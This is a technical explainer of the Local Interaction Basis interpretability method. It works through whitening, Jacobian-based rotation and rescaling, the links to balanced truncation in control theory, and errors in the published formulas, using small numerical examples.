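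If the theory paper's weight-decay argument is right, weights like the 10 on $f_3$ should be rare in practice. When $f_3$ is always 0, the loss gradient on its outgoing weights is zero, so weight decay shrinks them. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the modular addition networks with a learning rate of 0.001 and, apparently, a weight-decay coefficient of 1, so such a weight shrinks by about 0.1 percent per step at the full learning rate. A weight of 10 would fall to 1 in about 2,300 of the 60,000 training steps. If $f_3$ became active on some new input after training, it would have almost no effect on the network's output.

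Bushnaq and colleagues extend the argument to directions that mix several neurons. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and rotating the coordinates of a layer doesn't change that sum.

I find three gaps in this—

it depends on the data, on the optimizer and on how long training lasts.

Weight decay only removes weights that are useless on the *training* data. If $f_3$ varies on that data but not on the data used to compute LIB, training will have kept its weight at 10. The argument therefore doesn't apply when someone computes the basis on a narrower dataset than the network was trained on.

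The rotation argument also applies to the penalty but not to every optimizer. Suppose $f_2 = 2f_1$ on all inputs, so that the activations never vary along (2, −1). Plain gradient descent on the loss changes a unit's two weights in proportion to (1, 2), which is perpendicular to (2, −1), so it adds no weight along the dead direction. But Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This makes the step closer to (1, 1), which has a component along (2, −1). Training can then keep adding weight along a dead direction while weight decay removes it, and some may be left when training stops. The theory paper supports its claim only by reasoning, without measuring these weights in trained networks.

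### What whitening achieves

PCA ranks directions by variance. In the three-neuron layer, it would rank $f_1$ (variance 4) above $f_2$ (variance 1), although they matter equally to $y_1$. After whitening, every remaining direction has variance 1, so variance alone can't decide the ranking. The original variances still affect it because the outgoing weights now include the standard deviations, but only in combination with what the next layer does.

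Whitened coordinates can be rotated without becoming correlated. Without whitening, rotating the axes of $f_1$ and $f_2$ by 45 degrees gives $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$, whose covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. After whitening, the covariance under the same rotation is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. It stays zero under any rotation $V$, because the covariance matrix of the whitened activations is the identity $I$ and $V I V^T = I$.

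Whitening lets LIB make both Gram matrices diagonal, which a single rotation usually can't do. It turns $G$ into the identity, which rotations leave unchanged, so LIB can then choose a rotation that diagonalises $M$.

Whitening also keeps the result from depending on the coordinates the network uses. For example, scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias up by 100, and its outgoing weights down to match, multiplies the neuron's variance by 10,000, which could completely change the principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues show that whitening removes this dependence for any invertible linear change of coordinates. If the activations are whitened in both the old and new coordinates, the two results are related by a matrix $Q$, and both have covariance $I$. So $I = Q I Q^T$, and $Q$ can only be a rotation or reflection. The second transformation then has to determine which rotation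 to use.

### What it costs, and where to put the cut-off

The main cost is that whitening enlarges tiny directions until they are the same size as the others. Suppose that $f_3$ is not exactly zero but varies slightly, independently of the other two neurons, with standard deviation $s$. Whitening replaces it with $f_3/s$ and its weight in $y_1$ with $10s$. Whether the direction is worth keeping depends on the second number, which the activations alone don't reveal:

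| Standard deviation of $f_3$ | Variance | Whitening multiplies it by | New weight in $y_1$ | Share of the variance of $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 0.1 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ | 10 | 1 | 11% |

In the first row, whitening scales what may be noise up to the size of $\tilde f_1$, and it stays that large until the second transformation accounts for how little it affects the next layer. In the last row, $f_3$ has only 0.2 percent of the layer's total variance, so keeping only the principal components that make up 99 percent of the variance would discard it and lose 11 percent of the variance of $y_1$.

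A cut-off that is too high permanently discards information, whereas the second transformation can remove unneeded directions left by one that is too low. The choice matters because directions don't divide cleanly into active ones and ones with exactly zero variance. The theory paper says that the eigenvalues of real activations are never exactly zero. That is slightly too strong, since a ReLU neuron that is off for the whole dataset has zero variance, but most directions have at least some. Someone therefore has to decide how small an eigenvalue must be for its direction to be dropped.

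Bushnaq and colleagues set the default cut-off very low, at $10^{-15}$. Their pseudocode applies it to the eigenvalues, which are variances, so it corresponds to a standard deviation of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. All three rows of the table would be kept. Even some directions whose true variance is zero might be kept, because of rounding. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so if a layer's largest variance is 10, an eigenvalue that should be zero can come out at around $10^{-15}$. In single precision, with about 7 digits, it can come out at around $10^{-6}$. The default is therefore mostly a safeguard against dividing by zero, and it leaves nearly all the selection to the second transformation.

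The theory paper's criterion, the square root of the tolerated loss, would drop much more. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, it would drop every direction with a standard deviation below 0.01. But this criterion assumes that the weights change by about 1. If $s = 0.005$ in the example, changing the weight on $f_3$ by 1 adds $0.005^2 = 0.000025$ to the mean squared error, which is within the tolerance. Dropping $f_3$ changes its weight by 10 and adds 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. The criterion is safe for dropping directions only if the weights on them are small, so it again relies on the weight-decay argument, which has gaps.

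Any fixed cut-off also undoes some of the independence from coordinates. In the last row of the table, if the third neuron is a ReLU, we can divide its incoming weights and bias by $10^7$ and multiply its outgoing weights by $10^7$ without changing the function the network computes. But the neuron's variance then falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-16}$, below the default cut-off, so LIB drops a direction responsible for 11 percent of the variance of $y_1$. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme scale, but with a higher cut-off, a much smaller rescaling would have the same effect.

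Directions can also have low variance for very different reasons. A direction that fluctuates on every input with a standard deviation of 0.005 has a variance of 0.000025, and so does a direction that is 5 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest. A variance cut-off has to keep both or drop both, although the second might be a rare feature that the network uses.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerated loss according to the question one wants to answer. For instance, someone who trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points could set the tolerance to roughly the variance between them. This would separate what the networks have in common from what is specific to one training run, but it requires training the network more than once, which is rarely practical for a large language model.

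## Rotating and rescaling by influence on the next layer

Whitening does not determine how to rotate the axes. The second transformation sets the rotation based on the next layer, then drops the directions that have no effect there and scales the others in proportion to their effect.

### From Jacobians to features

LIB measures influence on the next layer's features, which it has already found, and not on that layer's neurons. Written out for $n$ inputs $x$ and whitened activations $\tilde f_j$, the Jacobian and its Gram matrix are

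$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f_i^{\,\text{next}}}{\partial \tilde f_j}, \qquad M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x).$$

In the three-neuron layer of the previous section, whitening left two coordinates, $\tilde f_1 = f_1/2$ and $\tilde f_2 = f_2$, and the next layer computes $y_1 = 2\tilde f_1 + 2\tilde f_2$ and $y_2 = \tilde f_1 - \tilde f_2$. Suppose that the next layer is the last one. Its features are then its principal components, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ already are these, since they are uncorrelated and have variances 8 and 2. The layer is linear, so all four inputs have the same Jacobian:

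$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = J^T J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(Stacking the four copies of $J$ gives a matrix with eight rows and singular values $\sqrt{32}$ and $\sqrt{8}$. To get the eigenvalues of $M$, square these and divide by the number of inputs, which gives 8 and 2.)

The diagonal entries of $M$ give the influence of each neuron. A step of one standard deviation in $f_1$ changes $y_1$ by 2 and $y_2$ by 1, so its influence is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. The influence of $f_2$ is also 5. The eigenvectors of $M$ lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 8 and 2. A unit step along the first changes only $y_1$, by $\sqrt 8$, and a unit step along the second changes only $y_2$, by $\sqrt 2$.

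The rotation and the scaling are therefore

$$V = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt 8 & 0 \\ 0 & \sqrt 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the features come out as

$$\hat f_1 = 2\tilde f_1 + 2\tilde f_2 = f_1 + 2f_2, \qquad \hat f_2 = \tilde f_1 - \tilde f_2 = 0.5f_1 - f_2.$$

These are exactly the two outputs. Each neuron affected both outputs, but each feature affects only one.

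In this example, a tiny direction that whitening has enlarged doesn't become a feature of its own. When $f_3$ has a standard deviation of 0.001, its whitened weight in $y_1$ is 0.01, as in the previous section's table, so the first row of $J$ becomes (2, 2, 0.01). $M$ is now a 3 × 3 matrix, but $J$ has only two rows, so one eigenvalue is exactly zero. The first feature is $f_1 + 2f_2 + 10f_3$, in which $f_3$ has its original weight, and LIB drops a leftover direction that consists almost entirely of $f_3$. The zero eigenvalue isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear layer, because the Jacobians of different inputs can differ, and the stack can then have more independent rows than the next layer has features.

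### A direction that varies but has no effect

Return to the case where $f_3$ is always zero, and set both weights of $y_2$ to zero as well. Now

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the same eigenvectors as before and eigenvalues 8 and 0. The activations vary along the second direction as much as they ever did, but its influence is zero, and multiplying by $\Lambda^{1/2}$ removes it. The only remaining feature is $f_1 + 2f_2$.

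In neuron coordinates, the lost direction is (2, −1), because raising $f_1$ by 2 and lowering $f_2$ by 1 leaves $f_1 + 2f_2$ unchanged. The activation vectors (2, −1) and (−2, 1) are far apart, but $y_1$ is 0 for both, and LIB assigns them the same feature value.

PCA cannot find this simplification. Its components here are the two neurons, with variances 4 and 1, and computing $y_1$ requires both, so PCA would describe the layer with two features when one is enough.

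Dropping the direction causes no error here because the layer is linear. In a nonlinear layer, a direction can have zero derivative at every data point even though larger changes along it affect the output. A later section covers how large the error from dropping such a direction can be.

### Why whitening has to come first

It may seem that the eigenvectors of the Jacobian Gram matrix would do the job without any whitening. Using the original weights of $f_1$ and $f_2$, with $y_2 = 0.5f_1 - f_2$ restored, the matrix is

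$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 5.53 and 0.72, and its eigenvectors give the coordinates $g_1 = 0.33f_1 + 0.94f_2$ and $g_2 = 0.94f_1 - 0.33f_2$. In terms of these,

$$y_1 = 2.22g_1 + 0.28g_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.78g_1 + 0.80g_2.$$

Each coordinate feeds both outputs. The two are also correlated, with a correlation coefficient of 0.42.

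The eigenvector calculation correctly makes the *columns* of the new weight matrix, (2.22, −0.78) and (0.28, 0.80), perpendicular up to rounding. But the entries of perpendicular columns can all be nonzero. For each output to depend on only one feature, the *rows* of the Jacobian must be perpendicular before the rotation, so that the eigenvectors can line up with them.

For a linear layer, whitening ensures this. If the whitened activations have covariance $I$, the next layer's features have covariance $J I J^T = JJ^T$. LIB has already made those features uncorrelated, so $JJ^T$ is diagonal and the rows of $J$ are perpendicular. The squared length $s$ of any nonzero row $\mathbf r$ is the variance of the corresponding next-layer feature. Since $M\mathbf r = J^TJ\mathbf r = s\,\mathbf r$, the row is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $s$. Scaling it to length one and multiplying by $\sqrt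 s$ gives back $\mathbf r$, so the new feature equals the next layer's feature. Bushnaq and colleagues prove this one-to-one pattern for linear networks of any depth in an appendix to the theory paper.

There is no such proof for nonlinear layers. Bushnaq and colleagues note that for a single data point, the singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions. This requires the freedom to choose the basis on both sides of the Jacobian, but LIB has already fixed the next layer's basis. For a whole dataset, they describe the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians as a guess at the best basis. In tests on five networks trained on modular addition from different random starting points, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five, but across the fully connected layer (MLP) in only three.

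### Making both matrices diagonal

Applying an invertible matrix $T$ to a layer's activations changes their covariance from $G$ to $TGT^T$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian $J$ becomes $JT^{-1}$, so $M$ becomes $(T^{-1})^T M\,T^{-1}$. For example, stretching an axis by a factor of 3 makes its variance 9 times as large and its mean squared derivative one ninth as large.

Applying this to each step, for the directions that LIB keeps, gives:

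| After | Activation Gram matrix | Jacobian Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | $I$ | $V^T\Lambda V$ |
| Rotating by $V$ | $V I V^T = I$ | $V(V^T\Lambda V)V^T = \Lambda$ |
| Scaling by $\Lambda^{1/2}$ | $\Lambda^{1/2} I \Lambda^{1/2} = \Lambda$ | $\Lambda^{-1/2}\Lambda\Lambda^{-1/2} = I$ |

Both matrices are diagonal after the rotation and stay diagonal after the scaling. In the final basis, each feature's variance equals its influence $\lambda$. In the example, $f_1 + 2f_2$ has variance 4 + 4 = 8 and $0.5f_1 - f_2$ has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The Jacobian Gram matrix is the identity, so a unit change in any one feature has the same mean squared effect on the next layer, and the unimportant features are those whose values stay small.

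The influences themselves don't depend on the basis. Under the change of coordinates $T$, the product $GM$ turns into $T(GM)T^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, and in the final basis the product is $\Lambda$. One can therefore find the influences directly in the neuron coordinates, without whitening anything, provided one has removed the dead directions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 1.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

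The eigenvalues of $GM$ are 8 and 2. Left-multiplying $GM$ by the row (1, 2) gives (8, 16), and left-multiplying it by (0.5, −1) gives (1, −2). LIB's read-out vectors are therefore the left eigenvectors of $GM$, and whitening, rotating and scaling is one way to compute them.

### Independence from the network's coordinates

An invertible recoding of a layer changes the whitened activations by at most a rotation or reflection $Q$. Bushnaq and colleagues show in the theory paper that the second transformation cancels $Q$.

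The recoded whitened activations are $Q\tilde{\mathbf f}$, so the new Jacobian Gram matrix is

$$QMQ^T = QV^T\Lambda VQ^T = (VQ^T)^T\,\Lambda\,(VQ^T).$$

It has the same eigenvalues as $M$, and its rotation is $VQ^T$ in place of $V$. The new features are

$$\Lambda^{1/2}\,(VQ^T)\,(Q\tilde{\mathbf f}) = \Lambda^{1/2}V\tilde{\mathbf f},$$

which are the old features. The only freedom left is the sign of each one, because if $\mathbf v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-\mathbf v$. (The exception is when two eigenvalues coincide, which leaves the axes within their shared plane undetermined and gets a section of its own below.)

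To try this on the example, record $u = f_1 + f_2$ and $v = f_2$ in place of the two neurons. The outputs become $y_1 = u + v$ and $y_2 = 0.5u - 1.5v$, and

$$GM = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 3.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6.5 & 4.5 \\ 1.5 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are again 8 and 2. The left eigenvector for 8 is (1, 1), and $u + v$ is $f_1 + 2f_2$, the same feature as before. PCA's first component changes with the encoding, from $f_1$ to $0.97u + 0.23v$, which equals $0.97f_1 + 1.20f_2$.

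Recoding the *next* layer doesn't change the result either, as long as the full transformation is also applied to that layer. Recoding can then only change the signs of its features, which flips the signs of the corresponding rows of $J$ and leaves $J^TJ$ unchanged.

### The same construction in control theory

Engineers who simulate fluids have a related problem. A simulation of a jet can have 100,000 variables, too many for real-time use, so they look for a small set of coordinates that still predicts how the flow will develop. They usually use PCA, which their field calls proper orthogonal decomposition. But in some flows, disturbances with very little energy strongly influence what happens next, and PCA discards them because they have low variance.

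*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) addresses this by combining two matrices. $W_x$ is the covariance of the system's states $x$ and corresponds to $G$. $W_g$ corresponds to $M$ and is the average product of gradients of a function $F$, which maps the current state to the system's outputs over the following time steps, up to a chosen time. Because $F$ covers more than the next step, the method is most similar to the global interaction basis, which measures influence on the network's final layer.

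Otto and colleagues look for a change of coordinates in which both matrices equal the same diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. In LIB's notation, this means multiplying by $\Lambda^{1/4}$ at the end instead of $\Lambda^{1/2}$, so that each coordinate has variance $\sqrt\lambda$ and mean squared derivative $\sqrt\lambda$. The idea goes back to balanced truncation, Moore's method for linear control systems. Otto and colleagues noticed that a more recent gradient-based method by Zahm and others is the same calculation with different matrices.

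This literature also proves something that the two LIB papers don't. Suppose one may keep only $r$ coordinates, and let $P$ be the projection that keeps them and sets the rest to zero. Otto and colleagues show that balancing minimizes

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left[W_g (I-P) W_x (I-P)^T\right],$$

the mean squared size of what the projection loses, weighted by how sensitive the outputs are to it. The minimum is the sum of the squared diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ for the dropped coordinates, which in LIB's notation is the sum of their influences. (With Gaussian states, a constant times this quantity also bounds the error in the outputs.)

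In the running example, keeping only $f_1 + 2f_2$ removes a total variance of 2 from $y_1$ and $y_2$, which equals the influence of the dropped feature. Keeping only $f_1$, the first principal component, removes a total variance of 5, because $y_1$ loses $2f_2$ (variance 4) and $y_2$ loses $f_2$ (variance 1). Keeping only $f_2$ also removes 5.

The result gives a good reason to drop directions in order of influence, but much weaker support for reading each remaining direction as a feature. The objective depends only on what $P$ keeps and discards, so mixing the kept coordinates with one another doesn't change it. That is fine for a fluid simulation, where any coordinates for the reduced state will do. Finding the best projection at every $r$ in turn does pick out individual axes, because each step adds one particular direction. But these are the best axes for compression, and a network could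 well compute with different ones.

Otto and colleagues also explain why gradients are needed, even though recording only inputs and outputs would take less computation. Suppose a linear function of $n$ variables depends on only $r$ directions. Finding those $r$ directions from recorded outputs alone generally requires sampling in all $n$ directions, whereas $r$ samples are almost always enough with gradients of random combinations of the outputs.

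Qi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems*, apply the same sequence of steps to electricity grids. They whiten one covariance, rotate to make the other diagonal, and rescale until the two are equal. They sort a system's states into four kinds, depending on whether the inputs can move a state and whether the state affects the outputs. The three-neuron layer has examples of three of these kinds. LIB keeps only directions that vary and have an effect, such as $f_1 + 2f_2$. Once $y_2$ is zero, it drops $0.5f_1 - f_2$, which varies but has no effect. In the original example, it also drops the neuron $f_3$, which would have an effect but never varies.

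Qi and colleagues measure effects on the outputs by displacing the simulated states by chosen amounts and recording how the outputs respond, rather than by taking derivatives. On two test grids, with 16 and 50 generators, they found this more accurate than balancing a linearized model, and it took a similar amount of computation. LIB also averages over the data instead of relying on a single linearization, but at each data point it uses only the first derivative.

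### Two inconsistencies in the published formulas

The LIB paper and the theory paper define the last two factors of the transformation differently, and each paper is also internally inconsistent about them. The example is small enough to check which version works.

The first problem is the order of $V$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}$. Equation 7 of the LIB paper has $\Lambda^{1/2}V$, which rotates first and then scales. Equations 15 and 16 have $V\Lambda^{1/2}$, which scales first. In the example, the second version multiplies $\tilde f_1$ by $\sqrt 8$ and $\tilde f_2$ by $\sqrt 2$ before rotating, and produces

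$$2\tilde f_1 + \tilde f_2 = f_1 + f_2, \qquad 2\tilde f_1 - \tilde f_2 = f_1 - f_2.$$

These have covariance 4 − 1 = 3, so they are correlated, and each of them feeds both outputs. Equation 7 is right. The pseudocode uses row vectors, which reverses the order of every product, so $V\Lambda^{1/2}$ correctly rotates first there. The order in Equations 15 and 16 may come from that convention. If the code follows the pseudocode, the mistake did not affect the experiments.

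The other problem is an exponent. Section 6.1 of the theory paper gives the whole transformation as

$$\left(D_M^{-1/2}\right)^{+} V \left(D_G^{-1/2}\right)^{+} U,$$

where $D_M$ is what the LIB paper calls $\Lambda$ and $D_G$ is $D$. Taken literally, the pseudo-inverse undoes the minus sign in both places. The last factor is then correct, but the first one multiplies by the standard deviations instead of dividing by them, and the variances 4 and 1 become 16 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. If the plus sign only means that zeros stay zeros, whitening works, but the last step divides by $\sqrt\lambda$. The surrounding text says that the first factor whitens, so the second reading is presumably the intended one. The theory paper's own Appendix A multiplies by $\Lambda^{1/2}$, as does the LIB paper.

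Here is what each choice of last scaling does in the example:

| Last scaling | Features | Variances | Diagonal of the Jacobian Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $y_1/\sqrt8,\ y_2/\sqrt2$ | 1, 1 | 8, 2 |
| $\Lambda^{1/4}$ (balancing) | $y_1/8^{1/4},\ y_2/2^{1/4}$ | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41 |
| $\Lambda^{1/2}$ (LIB) | $y_1,\ y_2$ | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |
| $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ (section 6.1) | $y_1/8,\ y_2/2$ | 0.125, 0.5 | 64, 4 |

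All four have the same axes and make both matrices diagonal, and the product of variance and squared derivative is always $\lambda$. The global interaction basis measures each layer's influence directly on the output, so the wrong exponent would change only the sizes of the features. It would do more damage in LIB, which measures the previous layer's influence on these features. With $\Lambda^{-1/2}$, the feature for $y_2$ has four times the variance of the feature for $y_1$, when it should have a quarter of it. LIB would then rank whatever leads to $y_2$ in the previous layer above whatever leads to $y_1$.

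The formulas seem to have changed a lot during the project. The documentation of *rib (LIB)* lists four ways of computing the basis and calls the Jacobian version the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version". It also mentions known counterexamples for one of the older versions.

### Counting features that lead nowhere

If the second transformation works, LIB should produce fewer features that vary without affecting anything downstream. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by hand in the five modular addition networks. They drew each network as a graph, with features as nodes and interaction strengths as edges. They then searched the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP for any with incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

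They report 14 such features for PCA and 3 for LIB. The PCA features that they list by number add up to 15:

| Network (random seed) | PCA | LIB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Total listed | 15 | 3 |

LIB has fewer affected features in every network, and the error of one in the count doesn't change the comparison. But the numbers are small, out of 125 features for each method, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the count a rough measure and expect some false positives. Both methods sort their features by importance, and none of the affected features listed is among the first 15, so PCA's leading features in these networks all seem to have some use.

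The test is also close to circular. Edge strength in these graphs is calculated by multiplying a feature's value by its derivative, squaring the result, and averaging over the data. LIB uses the same derivatives to decide which directions to drop. A low count therefore shows that the procedure works as intended on a trained network, but it is not independent evidence that the network uses the remaining features.

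The gap is wider in the layer just before the output, where PCA has many unconnected features and LIB has none. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this "in some sense trivial", because a fixed linear map follows that layer and one could run PCA after the map instead. They find the middle layer more interesting, and attribute the gap there to leftover information in the activations that later layers don't use and PCA has no simple way to exclude.

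## Working backwards from the last layer

Since each layer's influence depends on the next layer's finished features, LIB works from the output towards the input. The last layer gets only centring and a rotation to its principal components, without whitening:

$$C_{\text{final}} = U H.$$

### What each layer passes back

Let $A(x)$ be the Jacobian of the next layer's neurons with respect to this layer's neurons at input $x$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the next layer's *features* is $C_{\text{next}}A(x)$. Averaged over the data, its Gram matrix is

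$$N = \mathbb{E}\left[A^T\, C_{\text{next}}^T C_{\text{next}}\, A\right].$$

($N$ is the Jacobian Gram matrix in neuron coordinates. In whitened coordinates it becomes $M$.)

$N$ depends on the next layer's transformation only through the product $C_{\text{next}}^TC_{\text{next}}$. Rotating the next layer's features by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves this product unchanged, because $C_{\text{next}}^TQ^TQ\,C_{\text{next}} = C_{\text{next}}^TC_{\text{next}}$. Doubling one feature quadruples its contribution to $N$. So LIB passes the scales of the features back to the earlier layer, but not the choice of axes.

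Since $U^TU = I$, skipping the PCA in the last layer and starting from the raw outputs would give the same features in every other layer. The rotation only affects the last layer's own features and the interactions leading into them.

Multiplying out $C^TC$ for an intermediate layer gives that layer's own $N$, apart from any directions that LIB has dropped because they don't vary. The whole recursion is therefore

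$$N = \mathbb{E}\left[A^T N_{\text{next}}\, A\right], \qquad N_{\text{final}} = I.$$

To see it at work, take the layer with neurons $f_1$ (2 or −2) and $f_2$ (1 or −1) and the outputs $y_1 = f_1 + 2f_2$ and $y_2 = 0.5f_1 - f_2$. Its features turned out to be $y_1$ and $y_2$ themselves. Now put another layer in front of it, with neurons $e_1$ and $e_2$, such that $f_1 = e_1 + e_2$ and $f_2 = (e_1 - e_2)/2$. Then

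$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons $e_1$ and $e_2$ are uncorrelated and both have variance 2, so their influences are 2 × 4 = 8 and 2 × 1 = 2. The features are $2e_1$ and $e_2$, which again equal $y_1$ and $y_2$. The middle layer mixes two quantities that are separate in the layers before and after it, and LIB undoes the mixing.

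### Why the rescaling matters

Suppose LIB stopped after the rotation $V$ and left out the last factor, $\Lambda^{1/2}$. The product passed back would then be

$$C^TC = U^T D^{-1/2}\, V^T V\, D^{-1/2}\, U = U^T D^{-1} U = G^{-1},$$

the inverse of the covariance matrix. It contains no information about what the later layers do. In the example, $G^{-1}$ has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal, and $N$ for the earlier layer becomes half the identity matrix. Both influences are then 1, so LIB could no longer rank the two directions or even choose axes for them.

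Noise would also count as much as anything else. Suppose the network had another neuron $e_3$, independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The middle layer copies it as $f_3$, which enters $y_1$ with weight 1. A step of one standard deviation in $e_3$ changes the output by 0.001, so its mean squared effect should be $10^{-6}$. With $G^{-1}$, the step would count as one standard deviation of $f_3$, and its effect would be 1. Rescaling by $\Lambda^{1/2}$ prevents this by making $f_3$ count only for what it contributes to $y_1$.

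### Distances between outputs

Because $N_{\text{final}}$ is the identity, LIB ultimately measures every influence as a squared distance between output vectors. Whitening the last layer would be worse, since an output that hardly varies would then count as much as the main ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say in the theory paper, though, that they picked the squared error "arbitrarily", and that KL divergence would give different outputs different weights.

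Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, use nearly the same recursion to speed up training. They explicitly choose the starting matrix to be the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. This matrix is the identity for squared error (with a factor of one half), as in LIB, but not for other losses.

The difference can be large for a classifier, whose outputs are usually *logits*, scores that a further function (the softmax) turns into probabilities. Adding 5 to both logits of a two-class network moves the output vector by a squared distance of 50 but changes neither probability. A change that does affect the probabilities matters more on some inputs than on others. If the network gives the first class probability $p$ and the difference between the logits changes by a small amount $d$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12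 p(1-p)d^2$. The same change in the logits therefore produces a KL divergence about 250 times as large when $p$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.999, although the plain distance is the same in both cases.

Replacing the distance with KL divergence would take more than a different starting matrix, because the matrix for KL divergence changes from input to input. LIB uses one transformation per layer, so it would have to average this matrix before passing it back.

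The choice also makes LIB partly dependent on the network's coordinates. Changing the units of one output changes the features in every layer, although recoding a hidden layer doesn't change them.

### Deep linear networks

LIB provably gives the sparsest possible interactions in a network with no activation functions. In such a network, every layer's LIB features are the principal components of the output, and each feature feeds exactly one feature in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues prove this layer by layer, using singular value decompositions, but the recursion gives a shorter proof.

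Let $B$ be the product of all the weight matrices between some layer and the output, so that $\mathbf{y} = B\mathbf{f}$ for centred activations. All the Jacobians are constant, so the recursion gives $N = B^TB$. The output has covariance $G_y = BGB^T$. Let the row vector $\mathbf{u}$ be one of its principal directions, with length one and variance $d$, so that $\mathbf{u}G_y = d\,\mathbf{u}$. Then

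$$(\mathbf{u}B)\,G N = \mathbf{u}\,(BGB^T)\,B = d\,(\mathbf{u}B).$$

So $\mathbf{u}B$ is a left eigenvector of $GN$, and the previous section showed that LIB's read-out vectors are the left eigenvectors of this product. The corresponding feature is $\mathbf{u}B\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{u}\mathbf{y}$, a principal component of the output. Its size is right too, because LIB scales each feature until its variance equals its influence, and here both are $d$. None of this depends on which layer we started from. (As before, equal variances would leave the axes undetermined.)

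This is a sensible answer for a linear network, because its hidden layers could be replaced by a single matrix. The LIB basis makes this redundancy visible, since each feature passes through the layers unchanged. In the neuron basis, the same network may look densely connected.

However, sparse interactions don't guarantee meaningful features. Suppose a linear network has two neurons that represent the yes-or-no properties $p$ and $q$ from the first section, and its outputs are $(2p+q)/3$ and $(p+2q)/3$. The principal components of the output are proportional to $p+q$ and $p-q$. LIB uses PCA to choose the output basis and carries that choice backwards, so it uses these two mixtures in every layer, including the one where $p$ and $q$ each have their own neuron.

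### When the Jacobian changes from input to input

In a linear network, each basis direction in one layer maps to a single basis direction in the next. Whitening the earlier layer's activations makes the next layer's covariance $JJ^T$, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of $J$. The eigenvectors of $M = J^TJ$ are the right singular vectors of $J$, and $J$ maps each of them to a multiple of the corresponding left singular vector.

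When $J$ varies, $M$ is an average of $J^TJ$ over the data, and $J$ no longer determines the next layer's covariance in the same way. The axes may then not match, and LIB sometimes makes the interactions denser.

For instance, suppose a layer has two neurons, $a$ and $b$, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. Let the outputs be $y_1 = a$ and $y_2 = |b|$, which a network can compute as $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. Suppose $|b|$ isn't constant, and that for every data point $(a, b)$ there is a matching point $(-a, -b)$. Each neuron feeds one output, so the neuron basis is already as sparse as possible. The outputs are uncorrelated because flipping both signs negates $a$ but doesn't change $|b|$, so the last layer keeps $y_1$ and $y_2$ as its features.

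The Jacobian is diagonal, with entries 1 and either 1 or −1, so $A^TA$ is the identity on every input, and $N$ is the identity too. Therefore $GN = G$, whose eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). LIB's features are proportional to $a+b$ and $a-b$, and each feeds both outputs, which increases the number of interactions from two to four.

The changing sign of the second row causes the mismatch. After whitening, the dot product of the Jacobian's rows is 0.6 on half the inputs and −0.6 on the other half. The average is zero, so the next layer's two features are uncorrelated and LIB doesn't need to mix them. In this layer, $a$ and $b$ are correlated, so LIB must replace them with uncorrelated combinations. If $y_2$ were $b$ itself, the outputs would be correlated as well, LIB would mix both layers in the same way, and the interactions would be one-to-one.

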